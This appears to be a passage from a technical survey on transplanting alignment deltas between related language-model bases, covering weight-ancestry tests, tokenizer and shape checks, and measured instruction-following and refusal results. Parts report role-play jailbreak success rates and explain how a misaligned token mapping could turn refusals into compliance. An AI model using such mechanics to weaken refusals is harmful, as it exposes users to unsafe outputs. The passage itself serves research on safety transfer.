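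This account fits the branching experiments. Before the functions have settled, a different data order is enough to assign them differently, so even networks that start from identical random weights become incompatible. After the functions have settled, both copies start with the same assignment. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) supports this account by comparing top singular vectors, the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. Branches of one training run that connected linearly also tended to agree in these directions. Branches of two different runs neither connected linearly nor agreed in these directions, even when they split off at the same epoch and received their data in the same order. The link between linear connection and shared directions is only a correlation, but the comparison shows that the architecture and the data do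 not fix the directions by themselves.

Wang ran a more direct test on language models. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the feed-forward weights of the base and Instruct models had a cosine similarity of about 1.000, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 neurons in the base model's layer, the layer still computed the same function, but the similarity fell to 0.002. Reordering the attention heads in the same layer lowered the similarity of the attention weights from 0.9999 to 0.13. The original similarities could be that high only because post-training had left almost every neuron and head in place.

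A rough calculation shows how far fine-tuning is from being able to reassign them. Let w be the weights of a layer and Pw the same weights with all the neurons reordered. If different neurons have nearly unrelated weights of similar size, then

‖Pw − w‖² = 2‖w‖² − 2⟨Pw, w⟩ ≈ 2‖w‖²

so a complete reordering changes the weights by √2, or 141% of their own size. Reordering only a fraction p of the neurons changes them by √(2p). In Wang's measurements, post-training changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by 1.5% on average. Even if the whole of that change had gone into swapping neurons, it would have been enough for about one neuron in 9,000. For Llama-3.2-1B, which changed most at 15.6%, the limit is about 1.2% of the neurons.

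Continued pretraining can change the weights much more. The Coder and Math models had cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 with the Qwen2.5 base. A value of 0.7 could mean that 30% of the neurons had changed places, or that every neuron had stayed in place while its weight vector rotated by about 45 degrees. Wang's average would be the same in both cases, and neuron matching could undo only the reordering. Rotation seems more likely, because training moves weights in small steps, and two neurons could swap places only by passing through states in which neither works properly.

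### What a low barrier leaves open

A transplant needs more than mixtures that work. It needs the delta τ to have the same effect on the target base as on the source base:

f(x; θ_B + τ) − f(x; θ_B) ≈ f(x; θ_A + τ) − f(x; θ_A)

Here f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ for the input x. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) sets a similar goal, to preserve the effect of an update on the model's activations. If τ is small, the effect of adding it is roughly J(θ)τ, where J(θ) contains the derivative of every output with respect to every weight. To first order, the requirement then becomes

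J(θ_A)τ ≈ J(θ_B)τ

The two-neuron network illustrates this condition. Before τ is added, the original and swapped networks give the same output for x = (3, 1), but their activations are [3, 1] and [1, 3] respectively. The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is the activation of that weight's neuron, so with τ = [1, 0], the product Jτ is 3 in the original network and 1 in the swapped one.

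To see how this relates to the barrier, write δ = θ_B − θ_A for the difference between the two bases. To leading order, the mismatch is

J(θ_B)τ − J(θ_A)τ ≈ δᵀHτ

where H contains the second derivatives of an output with respect to pairs of weights. The right-hand side measures how much a move along δ alters the effect of a move along τ. Measuring the barrier means moving only along δ. None of the mixtures contains any part of τ, so a low barrier cannot by itself guarantee a small mismatch.

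A low barrier is good evidence that the neurons important for the test text are in the same places in both models. If the neurons were in a different order, mixing the two models' weights would have produced a damaged model, as it did in the small network. If they are in the same places, the weight difference τ will change the same neurons in both models.

The evidence does not cover neurons that barely affect the model's output on the test text. For example, we can add a third neuron with an output weight of 0 to the original two-neuron network in two ways. The new neuron computes relu(x1) in version A and relu(x2) in version B. Every mixture of A and B has the same outputs, so the barrier is exactly zero. If fine-tuning A then raises the new output weight from 0 to 1, A's output for x = (3, 1) rises from 2 to 5. Adding the same weight difference to B raises its output from 2 to 3, because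 its new neuron responds to x2 instead of x1.

Something similar could happen with safety training. A base model may have features that recognise a dangerous request but contribute little to predicting Wikipedia text. If later pretraining changed those features, the change would barely affect the loss barrier measured on Wikipedia, but a refusal delta that relies on them could fail. Measuring the loss on text that contains such requests would help, but only if the base model uses the features to predict that text.

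A high barrier does not prove that a transplant will fail. If two models differ only in the order of neurons that τ does not change, mixing the models does damage but adding τ works. This exception rarely applies to alignment deltas, because they change almost every weight tensor. Wang found only 2 of 339 weight tensors unchanged between the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and both were small.

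Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer between their OLMo 2 checkpoints works best within a linearly connected region. This explanation is reasonable, but they infer it from accuracy after transfer, which does not directly measure the loss barrier between the checkpoints.

One can also check the first-order condition directly by adding a small multiple of τ, such as 0.01τ, to each base model, running all four models on the same prompts, and comparing how each base model's outputs changed. This needs no training and can use the kind of prompt that matters, but it assumes that the effect of a small part of τ predicts the effect of the whole.

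*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* uses first-order reasoning for a weaker goal, lowering the target model's loss. If g is the gradient of that loss, adding τ changes the loss by about the sum of g_i τ_i over all weights. The method estimates the signs of g from a few labelled examples and keeps only the entries of τ with the opposite sign, so every remaining term lowers the loss. This can improve the target on those examples without reproducing τ's effect in the source model.

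### When weight arithmetic behaves linearly

If the first-order formula around θ_A were exact over a region that included θ_B and θ_B + τ, J would be the same at both bases and every transplant would work. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether fine-tuning stays within such a linear region even around a single base. They fine-tuned CLIP image models on eight tasks and added all eight task vectors to the original model. Then they added the same vectors to a linear approximation of that model, which keeps only the first-order effect. The next table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks, with the share of the gain calculated from their figures.

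| CLIP model | Original | Vectors added | Vectors added, first-order effect only | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 38% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 48% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% | 52% |

The first-order effect accounts for about half of the gain at best. For subtraction, the linear approximation instead overestimates the effect. Subtracting a task vector to make ViT-B/32 forget a task lowered accuracy on that task to 14.8% in the linear approximation, but only to 24.0% in the real model. So the condition J(θ_A)τ ≈ J(θ_B)τ is a useful first check, but a transplant at full strength also depends on effects that the condition leaves out.

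Task vectors nevertheless add up well in the real model, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain this by a property that they call weight disentanglement. Two task vectors τ_1 and τ_2 have it if each changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. For an input x from task 1, this means

f(x; θ_0 + α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2) = f(x; θ_0 + α_1τ_1)

and the same holds for task 2 with the vectors exchanged. The effect of each vector on its own task can be as nonlinear as it likes.

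A transplant produces the weights θ_B + τ, which equal θ_A + δ + τ, where δ = θ_B − θ_A. If the target base descends from the source base, δ is the task vector of its continued pretraining, so the transplant adds two task vectors to one model, the setting where task arithmetic has worked best. The equation also holds for an independently pretrained target, but δ is then the difference between two unrelated sets of weights, and there is no reason to expect disentanglement.

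In CLIP, disentanglement held only in a small region around the pretrained weights, and interference between tasks grew when the scaling coefficients rose above 1. A δ produced by training on trillions of tokens may lie far outside any such region. Disentanglement also comes from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, it averaged 48.5% accuracy on the individual tasks. Adding the eight resulting vectors to those same random weights gave 5.5%, against 5.3% with no training at all. As in the branching experiments, a common starting point was not enough.

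Fine-tuning the linear approximation itself strengthened the property and raised the combined accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 71.4% to 76.5%. This requires training the delta, so it isn't an option for someone who downloads two finished checkpoints and subtracts them.

All of this evidence comes from image models, and the definition assumes that the two tasks share no inputs. Alignment and continued pretraining usually do share inputs. For example, an instruction written in Chinese is an input for both the chat vector and the Chinese pretraining, and the Chinese-LLaMA transplant that gave only 65% of its answers in Chinese looks like a case of this interference. A refusal delta has the same problem, because a harmful request can come in any language or field that the target base learned after the split.

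## Checking ancestry, architecture and tokenizer before the addition

Adding a delta makes sense only if the two base models share an ancestor and their weights have the same shape and meaning. Their tokenizers, which cut text into tokens and give each one a number, must also number the tokens in the same way. Anyone with both sets of files can check all of this without training anything.

### Documentation and brand names

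The model card that developers usually publish with a checkpoint often names the model that training started from. This information matters as much for the subtraction as for the addition. Cao and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained the 8-billion-weight version of its reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama from the Llama 3.1 base, but the 70-billion version from Llama 3.3 Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. Subtracting Llama 3.3 Instruct from the 70-billion version leaves only what DeepSeek changed. Meta's refusal training is in both of those models and largely cancels out, so the difference would be a poor choice for transferring refusals.

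Brand names are a less reliable guide to ancestry than model cards. Llama 2 7B and the first LLaMA 7B both come from Meta and have the same architecture, but Meta pretrained them independently. Version 1.1 of the chat model Vicuna 7B descends from the first LLaMA, while version 1.5 descends from Llama 2. Models from different companies can also share an ancestor. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

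### Comparing the weights layer by layer

If the documentation is missing or vague, the weights themselves are the next place to look. For each weight matrix, write all the entries of the two versions as long vectors u and v and compute their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors of n independent random numbers with mean zero typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. One feed-forward matrix of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 × 4,096 entries, about 45 million, so chance would give around 0.00015. Trained weights are not independent random numbers, so this is only a rough guide, but even a similarity of 0.01 would be worth a closer look. The gains of the normalisation steps don't belong in this comparison because they are mostly positive, which makes any two models look alike.

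In Wang's measurements from the previous section, similarity stayed above 0.5 even for models with very long continued pretraining. A clearly positive similarity in every layer is good evidence of a shared ancestor, but a value near zero is ambiguous, because reordering the neurons of a related model also gives a value near zero.

### Testing for independent training

Zhu and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Common training methods treat all the neurons in a layer alike, so under this hypothesis every ordering of the first model's neurons was equally likely. A close match between neurons at the same positions would then be very unlikely.

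The simplest version shuffles the neurons of one model 99 times and checks whether the real ordering is closer to the other model than the shuffled ones. With 99 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of so close a match, or a closer one, between unrelated models.) A faster version avoids the shuffling:

1. Take the same feed-forward matrix from both models, with one row per neuron.
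2. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of the first matrix and every row of the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of rows with the highest total similarity.
4. Measure how far this pairing agrees with the stored order, using the Spearman rank correlation r, and convert r into a p-value.
5. Combine the p-values of all layers into one.

If row i of the first model pairs with row π(i) of the second, and each layer has h neurons, then

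r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

If the last two of five neurons are swapped, r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For unrelated models, r is close to 0. Step 5 uses Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over the L layers and compares the total to a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the Llama 7B architecture and descend from six separate pretraining runs. The next table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B. The last column gives the logarithm of the divergence between the two models' next-word predictions, so a lower value means more similar predictions.

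| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Shared ancestor | p-value from weights | Log divergence of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (first version) | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | No | 0.16 | −10.40 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |

Comparing weights perfectly separates Llama 2's three descendants from the models that don't descend from it. Comparing outputs does not, because the first LLaMA, which isn't a descendant, predicts text more like Llama 2 than any of the three do. Llemma is the hardest case for the weight test because it was trained on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number used to pretrain Llama 2, but its p-value is still as low as the computer can represent.

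#### Error rates

All 69 related pairs had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so the faster test missed none of them. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory guarantees, so the false alarm rate equals the chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.01 would produce one or two false alarms in 141 pairs. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ would produce practically none and still catch every related pair in this collection. However, the theory does not limit how many related pairs the test can miss, and the 69 pairs come from only a few families.

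Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo 7B models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and data order. The weight test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82 at four points during training, so similar training alone does not make the test flag two models as related.

#### When someone has reordered the neurons

Reordering the neurons defeats the test just described, but a second test by Zhu and colleagues withstands it. This test uses the gated feed-forward block, in which each neuron has one row in the gate matrix and one in the up matrix, and any reordering has to move both rows together. The test runs text through the two models and pairs their neurons twice, once by the gate values and once by the up values. The two pairings agree if the models are related, whatever order the neurons are in, and agree only by chance if they are not.

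This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs behaved like proper p-values, and it identified all 69 related pairs. It also held up against a deliberate attack in which Zhu and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of Vicuna v1.5 one at a time with new blocks twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the old ones. The result for the replaced block stayed below 10⁻²⁶ every time. But on the two OLMo models, one of the four values was 0.027, a false alarm at the usual 5% level, so a strict threshold is sensible here too.

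The two tests together suggest what to do next:

| Test in stored order | Test that allows reordering | Likely relation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Related | Shared ancestor, neurons in place | Measure the loss barrier, then add the delta |
| Unrelated | Related | Shared ancestor, neurons reordered | Reorder the delta to match before adding it |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Probably no shared ancestor | Do not add the delta unchanged |

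Even a result in the first row only justifies going on to the next check. The test is so sensitive that a tiny p-value is little indication of how close the models still are. With 11,008 neurons, a rank correlation of only 0.1 in a single layer gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. The null hypothesis also concerns the random starting weights, so two models that shared only those weights would count as related. In the branching experiments with image classifiers, such pairs were incompatible. Zhu and colleagues also note that their tests cannot distinguish a parent and its descendant from two descendants of a common ancestor, but a transplant can work in either case.

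Some models are only partly related. Some layers of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid-architecture model, came from Mistral-7B. In the first block, the attention query matrices gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while the gate and up matrices gave 0.52 and 0.72. When someone may have assembled a model from parts, checking each matrix separately is better than using a combined p-value.

Other provenance methods work from a model's outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers family trees of models from similarities in their outputs, but these can also come from similar training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests of whether one model's training was independent of another's. The tests require the first model's training data and either a lot of generated text or several retrained models. Someone planning a transplant already has both sets of weights,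 so they have little reason to use either method.

### Did Llama 3.1 8B descend from Llama 3 8B?

Much of the evidence for transplants between releases comes from this pair, so its ancestry matters, but Meta's published figures do not establish it. In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta (2024) describes the training data as "a new mix of publicly available online data" and gives a total of more than 15 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, gives about 15 trillion for Llama 3. These descriptions fit a new run from random weights, but they also fit further training of Llama 3 if Meta included the earlier tokens in the total.

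Researchers sometimes assume that two models share a pretrained ancestor. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) calls Llama 3.1 8B "an incremental update" to Llama 3 8B, but it cites no evidence and describes the update's benefits only as expected.

The indirect evidence is much better. Cao and colleagues subtracted each base model's weights from those of its Instruct version and found that the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 deltas were notably similar. They attribute this to shared post-training data, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If the neurons in the two base models were in unrelated orders, even identical post-training would have changed different positions, and the cosine similarity of the deltas would be near zero.

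Transplants between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 also work in both directions. Lin and colleagues raised the Llama 3 base's IFEval score from 34.5% to 76.6% by adding the Llama 3.1 delta. This seems unlikely to happen between models that were pretrained independently or shared only their random starting weights.

The two 8B models very probably share a pretrained ancestor. It could be the finished Llama 3 base or an earlier checkpoint, and successful transplants are not enough to tell which. A direct comparison of the weights would be stronger evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. Both checkpoints are public and have the same architecture, so anyone who wants to rely on this pair can first compare their weights in stored order.

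### Differences in shape

The configuration file of a checkpoint lists the sizes that determine the shapes of its weight matrices. The next table compares five models.

| Model | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Feed-forward neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 11,008 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 13,824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
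| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 |

No two of these models allow a complete addition. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are a risky pair because they have the same number of layers and the same width, and some of their attention matrices have identical shapes. A script that skips mismatched matrices would therefore run without an error and add part of the delta to an unrelated model. It is safer to let the program stop at the first mismatch.

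The Llama 3.2 1B and 3B models show that a shared ancestor does not guarantee matching shapes. Meta made both by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, removing parts of the network and training the rest further. Zhu and colleagues inferred which layers Meta probably kept. In the first layer of the 3B model, the surviving neurons were spread across the original 14,336, so keeping only the first 8,192 rows of the delta would assign nearly all the changes to the wrong neurons.

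The number and width of the attention heads can also change the matrix shapes. With grouped-query attention, 8 key heads of width 128 give a key matrix with 1,024 rows, while 32 key heads of the same width give 4,096. But 64 query heads of width 64 and 32 query heads of width 128 both give 4,096 rows, so the head count must be checked separately.

Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward block with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. If the target has more experts than the source, the delta contains no weights for the extra ones, and the router matrices differ in size. Even if the numbers match, the experts can be in a different order, as neurons can.

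### Equal shapes with a different meaning

Some differences do not show in the shapes at all. One is the speed of the rotations in rotary position encoding. Pair number i of a head's coordinates turns by ω_i per token of distance, where

ω_i = b^(−2i/D)

D is the width of the head, i counts from 0, and b is a constant in the configuration file. For a head of width 128, pair 32 turns by 0.01 radians per token if b is 10,000, but by only 0.0014 if b is 500,000. If the query and key point in the same direction in this pair and are 100 tokens apart, the pair contributes cos(1) = 0.54 of its full value to the attention score with the first setting and cos(0.14) = 0.99 with the second, even though the weights are the same.

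Developers often change these settings to let a model handle longer text. The transplanted model should keep the target's settings, since the target's weights have adapted to them. But the query and key parts of the delta come from training under the source's settings and may work less well over long distances. Llama 3.1 handles up to 128,000 tokens, many more than Llama 3. Transplants between the two did well on short test questions, but this doesn't show that they would do well on long documents.

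Normalisation can cause similar trouble. Two models' gains can have the same shapes even if one model uses LayerNorm and the other RMSNorm, or if one normalises each block's input and the other its output. Checkpoints may also differ in whether the gains have been multiplied into the next weight matrix. If a gain is 0.5 and the weight that follows it is 2.0, a checkpoint that has merged them stores 1.0 for that weight. Subtracting one version from the other gives a difference of 1.0 even without any training. File formats can also store the rotary coordinates in different orders, so all three checkpoints should be in the same format.

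Adding the delta back to the source base at α = 1 is an easy way to catch file-handling mistakes, because the result should behave like the aligned model, apart from rounding. This check cannot reveal a mismatch with the target, so one still has to compare the configuration files line by line.

### What happens between models of different sizes

In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer knowledge from Llama 2 13B Chat to Llama 2 7B Chat through the weights. To make the shapes match, they selected layers and neurons from the larger model and reduced the width with standard methods. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, adding the result directly lowered the smaller model's score from 44.2% to below 23%, and in several cases to zero.

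They then compared an existing method called Seeking, which picks the weights that matter most for a task, with their own method, LaTen. LaTen trains a small extra network on fewer than 100 examples to convert the larger model's weights before adding them.

| Test | 7B Chat | 13B Chat | 7B with Seeking, no further training | 7B with LaTen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.20 | 52.90 | 38.50 | 44.40 |
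| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 16.07 | 20.55 | 7.28 | 20.47 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 14.05 | 18.75 | 0.61 | 14.63 |
| MBPP (Python programming) | 17.80 | 19.20 | 0.00 | 18.20 |

Only the gain in mathematics is sizable. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the improvement there is one more correct answer. Tan and colleagues also say that finding the best checkpoint took several attempts. Better source models did not help either. CodeLlama-13B-Python solves 47.56% of HumanEval, but after LaTen transferred weights from it to the 7B model, the 7B model scored 14.02%, no better than before.

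Tan and colleagues blame an incompatibility between models of different sizes. They support this with centered kernel alignment, the similarity measure from the previous section. Its averages for four kinds of matrices ranged from 0.41 to 0.69. These averages include every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, even first with last, so moderate values are not surprising.

The experiments are too limited to support the word "unbridgeable" in the paper's subtitle. They cover one pair of sizes, and the two models also lack a shared ancestor, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of ancestry. LaTen also transfers selected weights from the larger model without subtracting a base, so the experiments don't test alignment deltas. A pruned pair such as Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B would make a better test of size alone. In practice, trimming a delta to fit a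 model of a different size will probably do harm, and more elaborate methods for unequal widths need to be shown to work on the models in question.

### Why the tokenizers have to agree

The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. When the tokenizer turns a piece of text into the number i, the model looks up row i and starts its computation from that vector. The output layer usually has one row per token too. If h is the final vector of the residual stream and o_i is row i of the output layer, the score for token i coming next is o_i · h.

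Suppose row 1 of the output layer stands for "Sorry" in the source and "Sure" in the target, and row 2 stands for "Sure" in the source and "Sorry" in the target. In the source, alignment has raised the score of "Sorry" as the first word of a reply to a harmful request and lowered the score of "Sure". Adding the delta row by row raises "Sure" and lowers "Sorry" in the target, which makes the target more likely to comply.

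Adding a delta between models whose tokenizers order their tokens differently is the same kind of error as adding it to reordered neurons, but it is much easier to correct because the tokenizer files map each token to its row. The check is to compare the two vocabularies entry by entry, since vocabularies of equal size can still differ. If they contain the same tokens in a different order, reordering the delta's rows corrects the mismatch exactly.

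#### Added vocabulary

Continued pretraining in a new language often begins with adding tokens for that language, since the old tokenizer cuts its words into many small pieces. If the developers appended the new tokens at the end, the old embedding rows still correspond in the two models. One can then add the delta to those rows and leave the new rows unchanged. The new tokens miss any changes that alignment made to the embeddings, but they still pass through the layers that received the delta.

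#### Chat-format tokens

Aligned models expect a conversation in a fixed format, often with special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. The vocabulary of the base model may already reserve rows for these tokens, although pretraining never used them. Write a, s and t for the row of such a token in the aligned model, the source base and the target base. The transplant at α = 1 produces

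t + (a − s)

which equals a, the trained row, if t = s. This holds if the target inherited the unused row from the shared ancestor and nothing has changed it since. If the target's developers gave the row new random values or used the token for another purpose, the sum is wrong. With α = 0.5 the row moves only halfway even when t = s. Copying the row a directly into the target avoids both problems, as long as the target does not already use the token for something else.

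### Leaving out the embedding and output layers

When the vocabularies differ, the usual remedy is to add the delta everywhere except in the embedding and output layers. Huang and colleagues did this with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model that descends from Mistral-7B through continued pretraining but has a vocabulary of a different size. They added the Mistral Instruct delta with a coefficient of 0.5, and the resulting model scored higher than Breeze's own Instruct version on their test of instruction following.

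The experiment shows that the remedy can work, but not how much is lost by leaving out the matching rows. Huang and colleagues did not report a version that included those rows, and the halved coefficient also weakened the rest of the delta.

The share of weights in the embedding and output layers depends on the vocabulary size. At a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives the two layers together 262 million weights, under 4% of a model with 7 billion. A vocabulary of 128,000 gives them 1.05 billion, about 13% of a model with 8 billion. Even a small share can matter if it includes the rows for the chat-format tokens. Without the trained versions of those rows, the model may not detect where the user's message ends, or may fail to end its answer. Formats made of ordinary characters carry less risk because the base model has already learned those characters.

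One can estimate the loss before changing the target model by putting the base model's embedding and output layers back into the aligned source model and running the intended tests. If the model still follows instructions and refuses as before, the delta does not depend much on those two layers. If it does clearly worse, the transplant will probably suffer as well, and it is worth adding the delta at least to the rows of tokens that both vocabularies contain.

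### Remapping embeddings between tokenizers

For tokens that only the target has, one can build the missing part of the delta from tokens of the source. The simplest method cuts the new token into k pieces p_1, ..., p_k with the source's tokenizer and averages their rows:

τ(new token) = (τ(p_1) + ... + τ(p_k)) / k

More elaborate methods take a weighted average of similar tokens' rows or train a small network to predict the row. Most are designed to give a model a whole new vocabulary. A transplant requires less new information, because the target base already has trained rows for its own tokens and lacks only the change that alignment would have made to them.

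Averaging ignores the order of the pieces, so "overturn" and "turnover" would get the same row if the source cuts both into "over" and "turn". The output layer has a further problem. The source predicts a word of two pieces in two steps, and the probability of the word is the product

P(p_1) × P(p_2 given p_1)

The target model predicts the same word in one step with a single score, and averaging the two output rows does not reproduce the product of the two token probabilities.

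Remapping also leaves the layers in between unchanged. Their part of the delta was learned from text split by the source's tokenizer, which might divide a word into three tokens, so that the model could only work out its meaning at the last one. In the target, the same word may be a single token. This should matter little if the two tokenizers agree on most text. But they may disagree on most of the text that the transplanted model has to handle, as can happen when the target has a new vocabulary for its main language. In that case, correcting the embedding rows cannot restore the inputs on which the delta was trained.

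## Adding the difference to a base that has been pretrained further

If two models pass these checks, adding the delta takes minutes, but it remains uncertain how much the target's extra pretraining has changed the parts of the network that the delta acts on. Huang and colleagues published the first full description of the method in 2023, and their study is one of the few to measure refusals as well as instruction following.

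### The Chinese chat vector

Huang and colleagues took their Traditional Chinese version of LLaMA-2 13B and compared adding the whole LLaMA-2-chat delta to it, fine-tuning it on Chinese examples that GPT-4 generated, and doing both. They also tried the reverse order, starting from LLaMA-2-chat and then running the Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning.

The quality scores are GPT-4's grades for answers to the 80 translated questions of the Vicuna benchmark. To test safety, Huang and colleagues used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and privacy, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was safe. They also ran 1,000 role-play attacks, which try to get a harmful answer by giving the model a role to play. The average column in the next table is the mean of the seven categories.

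| Model | Vicuna score | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, average | Unsafe, role-play attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese base, fine-tuned | 6.13 | 66.0% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Chinese base + delta | 7.03 | 13.5% | 6.1% | 23.0% |
| Chinese base, fine-tuned, + delta | 7.37 | 7.5% | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| LLaMA-2-chat, then Chinese training | 6.46 | 13.0% | 7.9% | 31.3% |

The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 132 of the 200 insult prompts. Adding the delta reduced this to 15. The Chinese fine-tuning examples had taught the model to answer questions but apparently not to refuse, and the delta added the refusals even though it came from a mainly English model.

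The improvement was uneven. On prompts about physical harm, the fine-tuned model was already at 1.5%, and the Chinese base with only the delta did worse, at 5.5%, though this difference of eight answers may be chance. Role-play attacks still succeeded between 23% and 32% of the time against the models with the delta. There is no figure for the original LLaMA-2-chat on the same attacks, so the weakness may have been inherited from that model rather than caused by adding the delta to a different base.

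The last two rows of the table combine alignment and further training in different orders. Adding the delta at the end gave a better score and fewer than half as many unsafe answers as aligning first and training afterwards. This is likely because continued training gradually weakens alignment, and no training follows when the delta is added last. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3 8B. After 500 million tokens of continued pretraining, base models with the delta beat the instruct models in the comparison by 4 points on average, and after 1 billion tokens by 5. If continued training weakens alignment, the gap should grow with the number of tokens, as it did here.

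Huang and colleagues repeated the quality test with other models. A Korean LLaMA-2 base with 7 billion weights scored 6.08 with the delta, while a fine-tuned version without it scored 4.15. Breeze scored 7.77 with half of the Mistral Instruct delta, while its own Instruct version scored 7.34. The Traditional Chinese base scored 7.28 with the delta from Xwin and 6.85 with the delta from Tülu 2, both of which are LLaMA-2 chat models. These tests measured only answer quality, so the evidence on refusals comes from two Chinese bases.

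The delta also preserved skills that Chinese fine-tuning destroyed. On the English questions, the fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights scored 1.64, while the same base with the delta scored 7.04, not far below the 7.91 of LLaMA-2-chat. Huang and colleagues conclude that the base's knowledge survives the addition too, but their evidence is thin. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Traditional Chinese, the base scored 25.91% before the addition and 26.93% after it. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the base showed almost no knowledge that the addition could have erased.

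### English refusals of Chinese requests

Chinese-LLaMA answered in English much more often on the safety prompts than on ordinary questions. With the full delta, only 20.9% of its answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, compared with 65.0% for ordinary questions. The Traditional Chinese base also answered in Chinese less often on the safety prompts (62.6%) than on ordinary questions (92.5%).

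Refusals probably suffered more because LLaMA-2-chat had learned them as a fairly small set of English sentences. A delta that makes the model more likely to refuse would then also make it more likely to start with those English words. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks in Chinese where to get drugs, and the model refuses in English.

They tried to fix this by halving the delta:

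| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Vicuna score | Safety answers in Chinese | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base + full delta | 7.07 | 20.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Base + half delta | 4.61 | 99.9% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no delta | 7.58 | 100% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned + full delta | 7.86 | 48.1% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned + half delta | 7.89 | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Halving the delta restored the language in both models, but it also removed much of the safety in the base without fine-tuning. Nearly half of that model's answers to the insult prompts were unsafe. The fine-tuned model's rate of unsafe answers stayed low because it was already 1.7% without a delta, so its result is weak evidence of how well half a delta can make a model refuse.

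The first row also looks safer than it would be in use. GPT-3.5 judged whether an answer rejected an unsafe request, but its instructions did not mention the answer's language. The model with the 0.7% unsafe rate turns down Chinese users mostly in English. Someone choosing by the unsafe rate alone would pick this model, and its users would be unhappy with it.

### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Lin and colleagues swapped the deltas of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, adding each to the other model's base without scaling. With the Llama 3 delta on the Llama 3.1 base, the recovered fraction ranged from 0.34 on MATH to 1.06 on IFEval, with 0.78 on GSM8K.

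Those fractions compare the transplant with Meta's newer post-training, so a low value could mean that the delta transferred poorly or that it was weaker to begin with. To distinguish these, the next table uses Lin and colleagues' scores to compare each delta's gain on the new base with its gain on its own base, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama 3 delta on Llama 3 | Llama 3 delta on Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 delta on Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 delta on Llama 3 |
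|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | +42.1 | +46.9 | +44.1 | +42.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | +25.5 | +23.2 | +29.9 | +27.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +11.5 | +10.6 | +31.0 | +27.4 |
| HumanEval+ (Python programming) | +25.6 | +25.6 | +31.1 | +31.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +9.2 | +10.7 | +9.4 | +3.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.8 | −1.7 | +6.1 | +3.3 |

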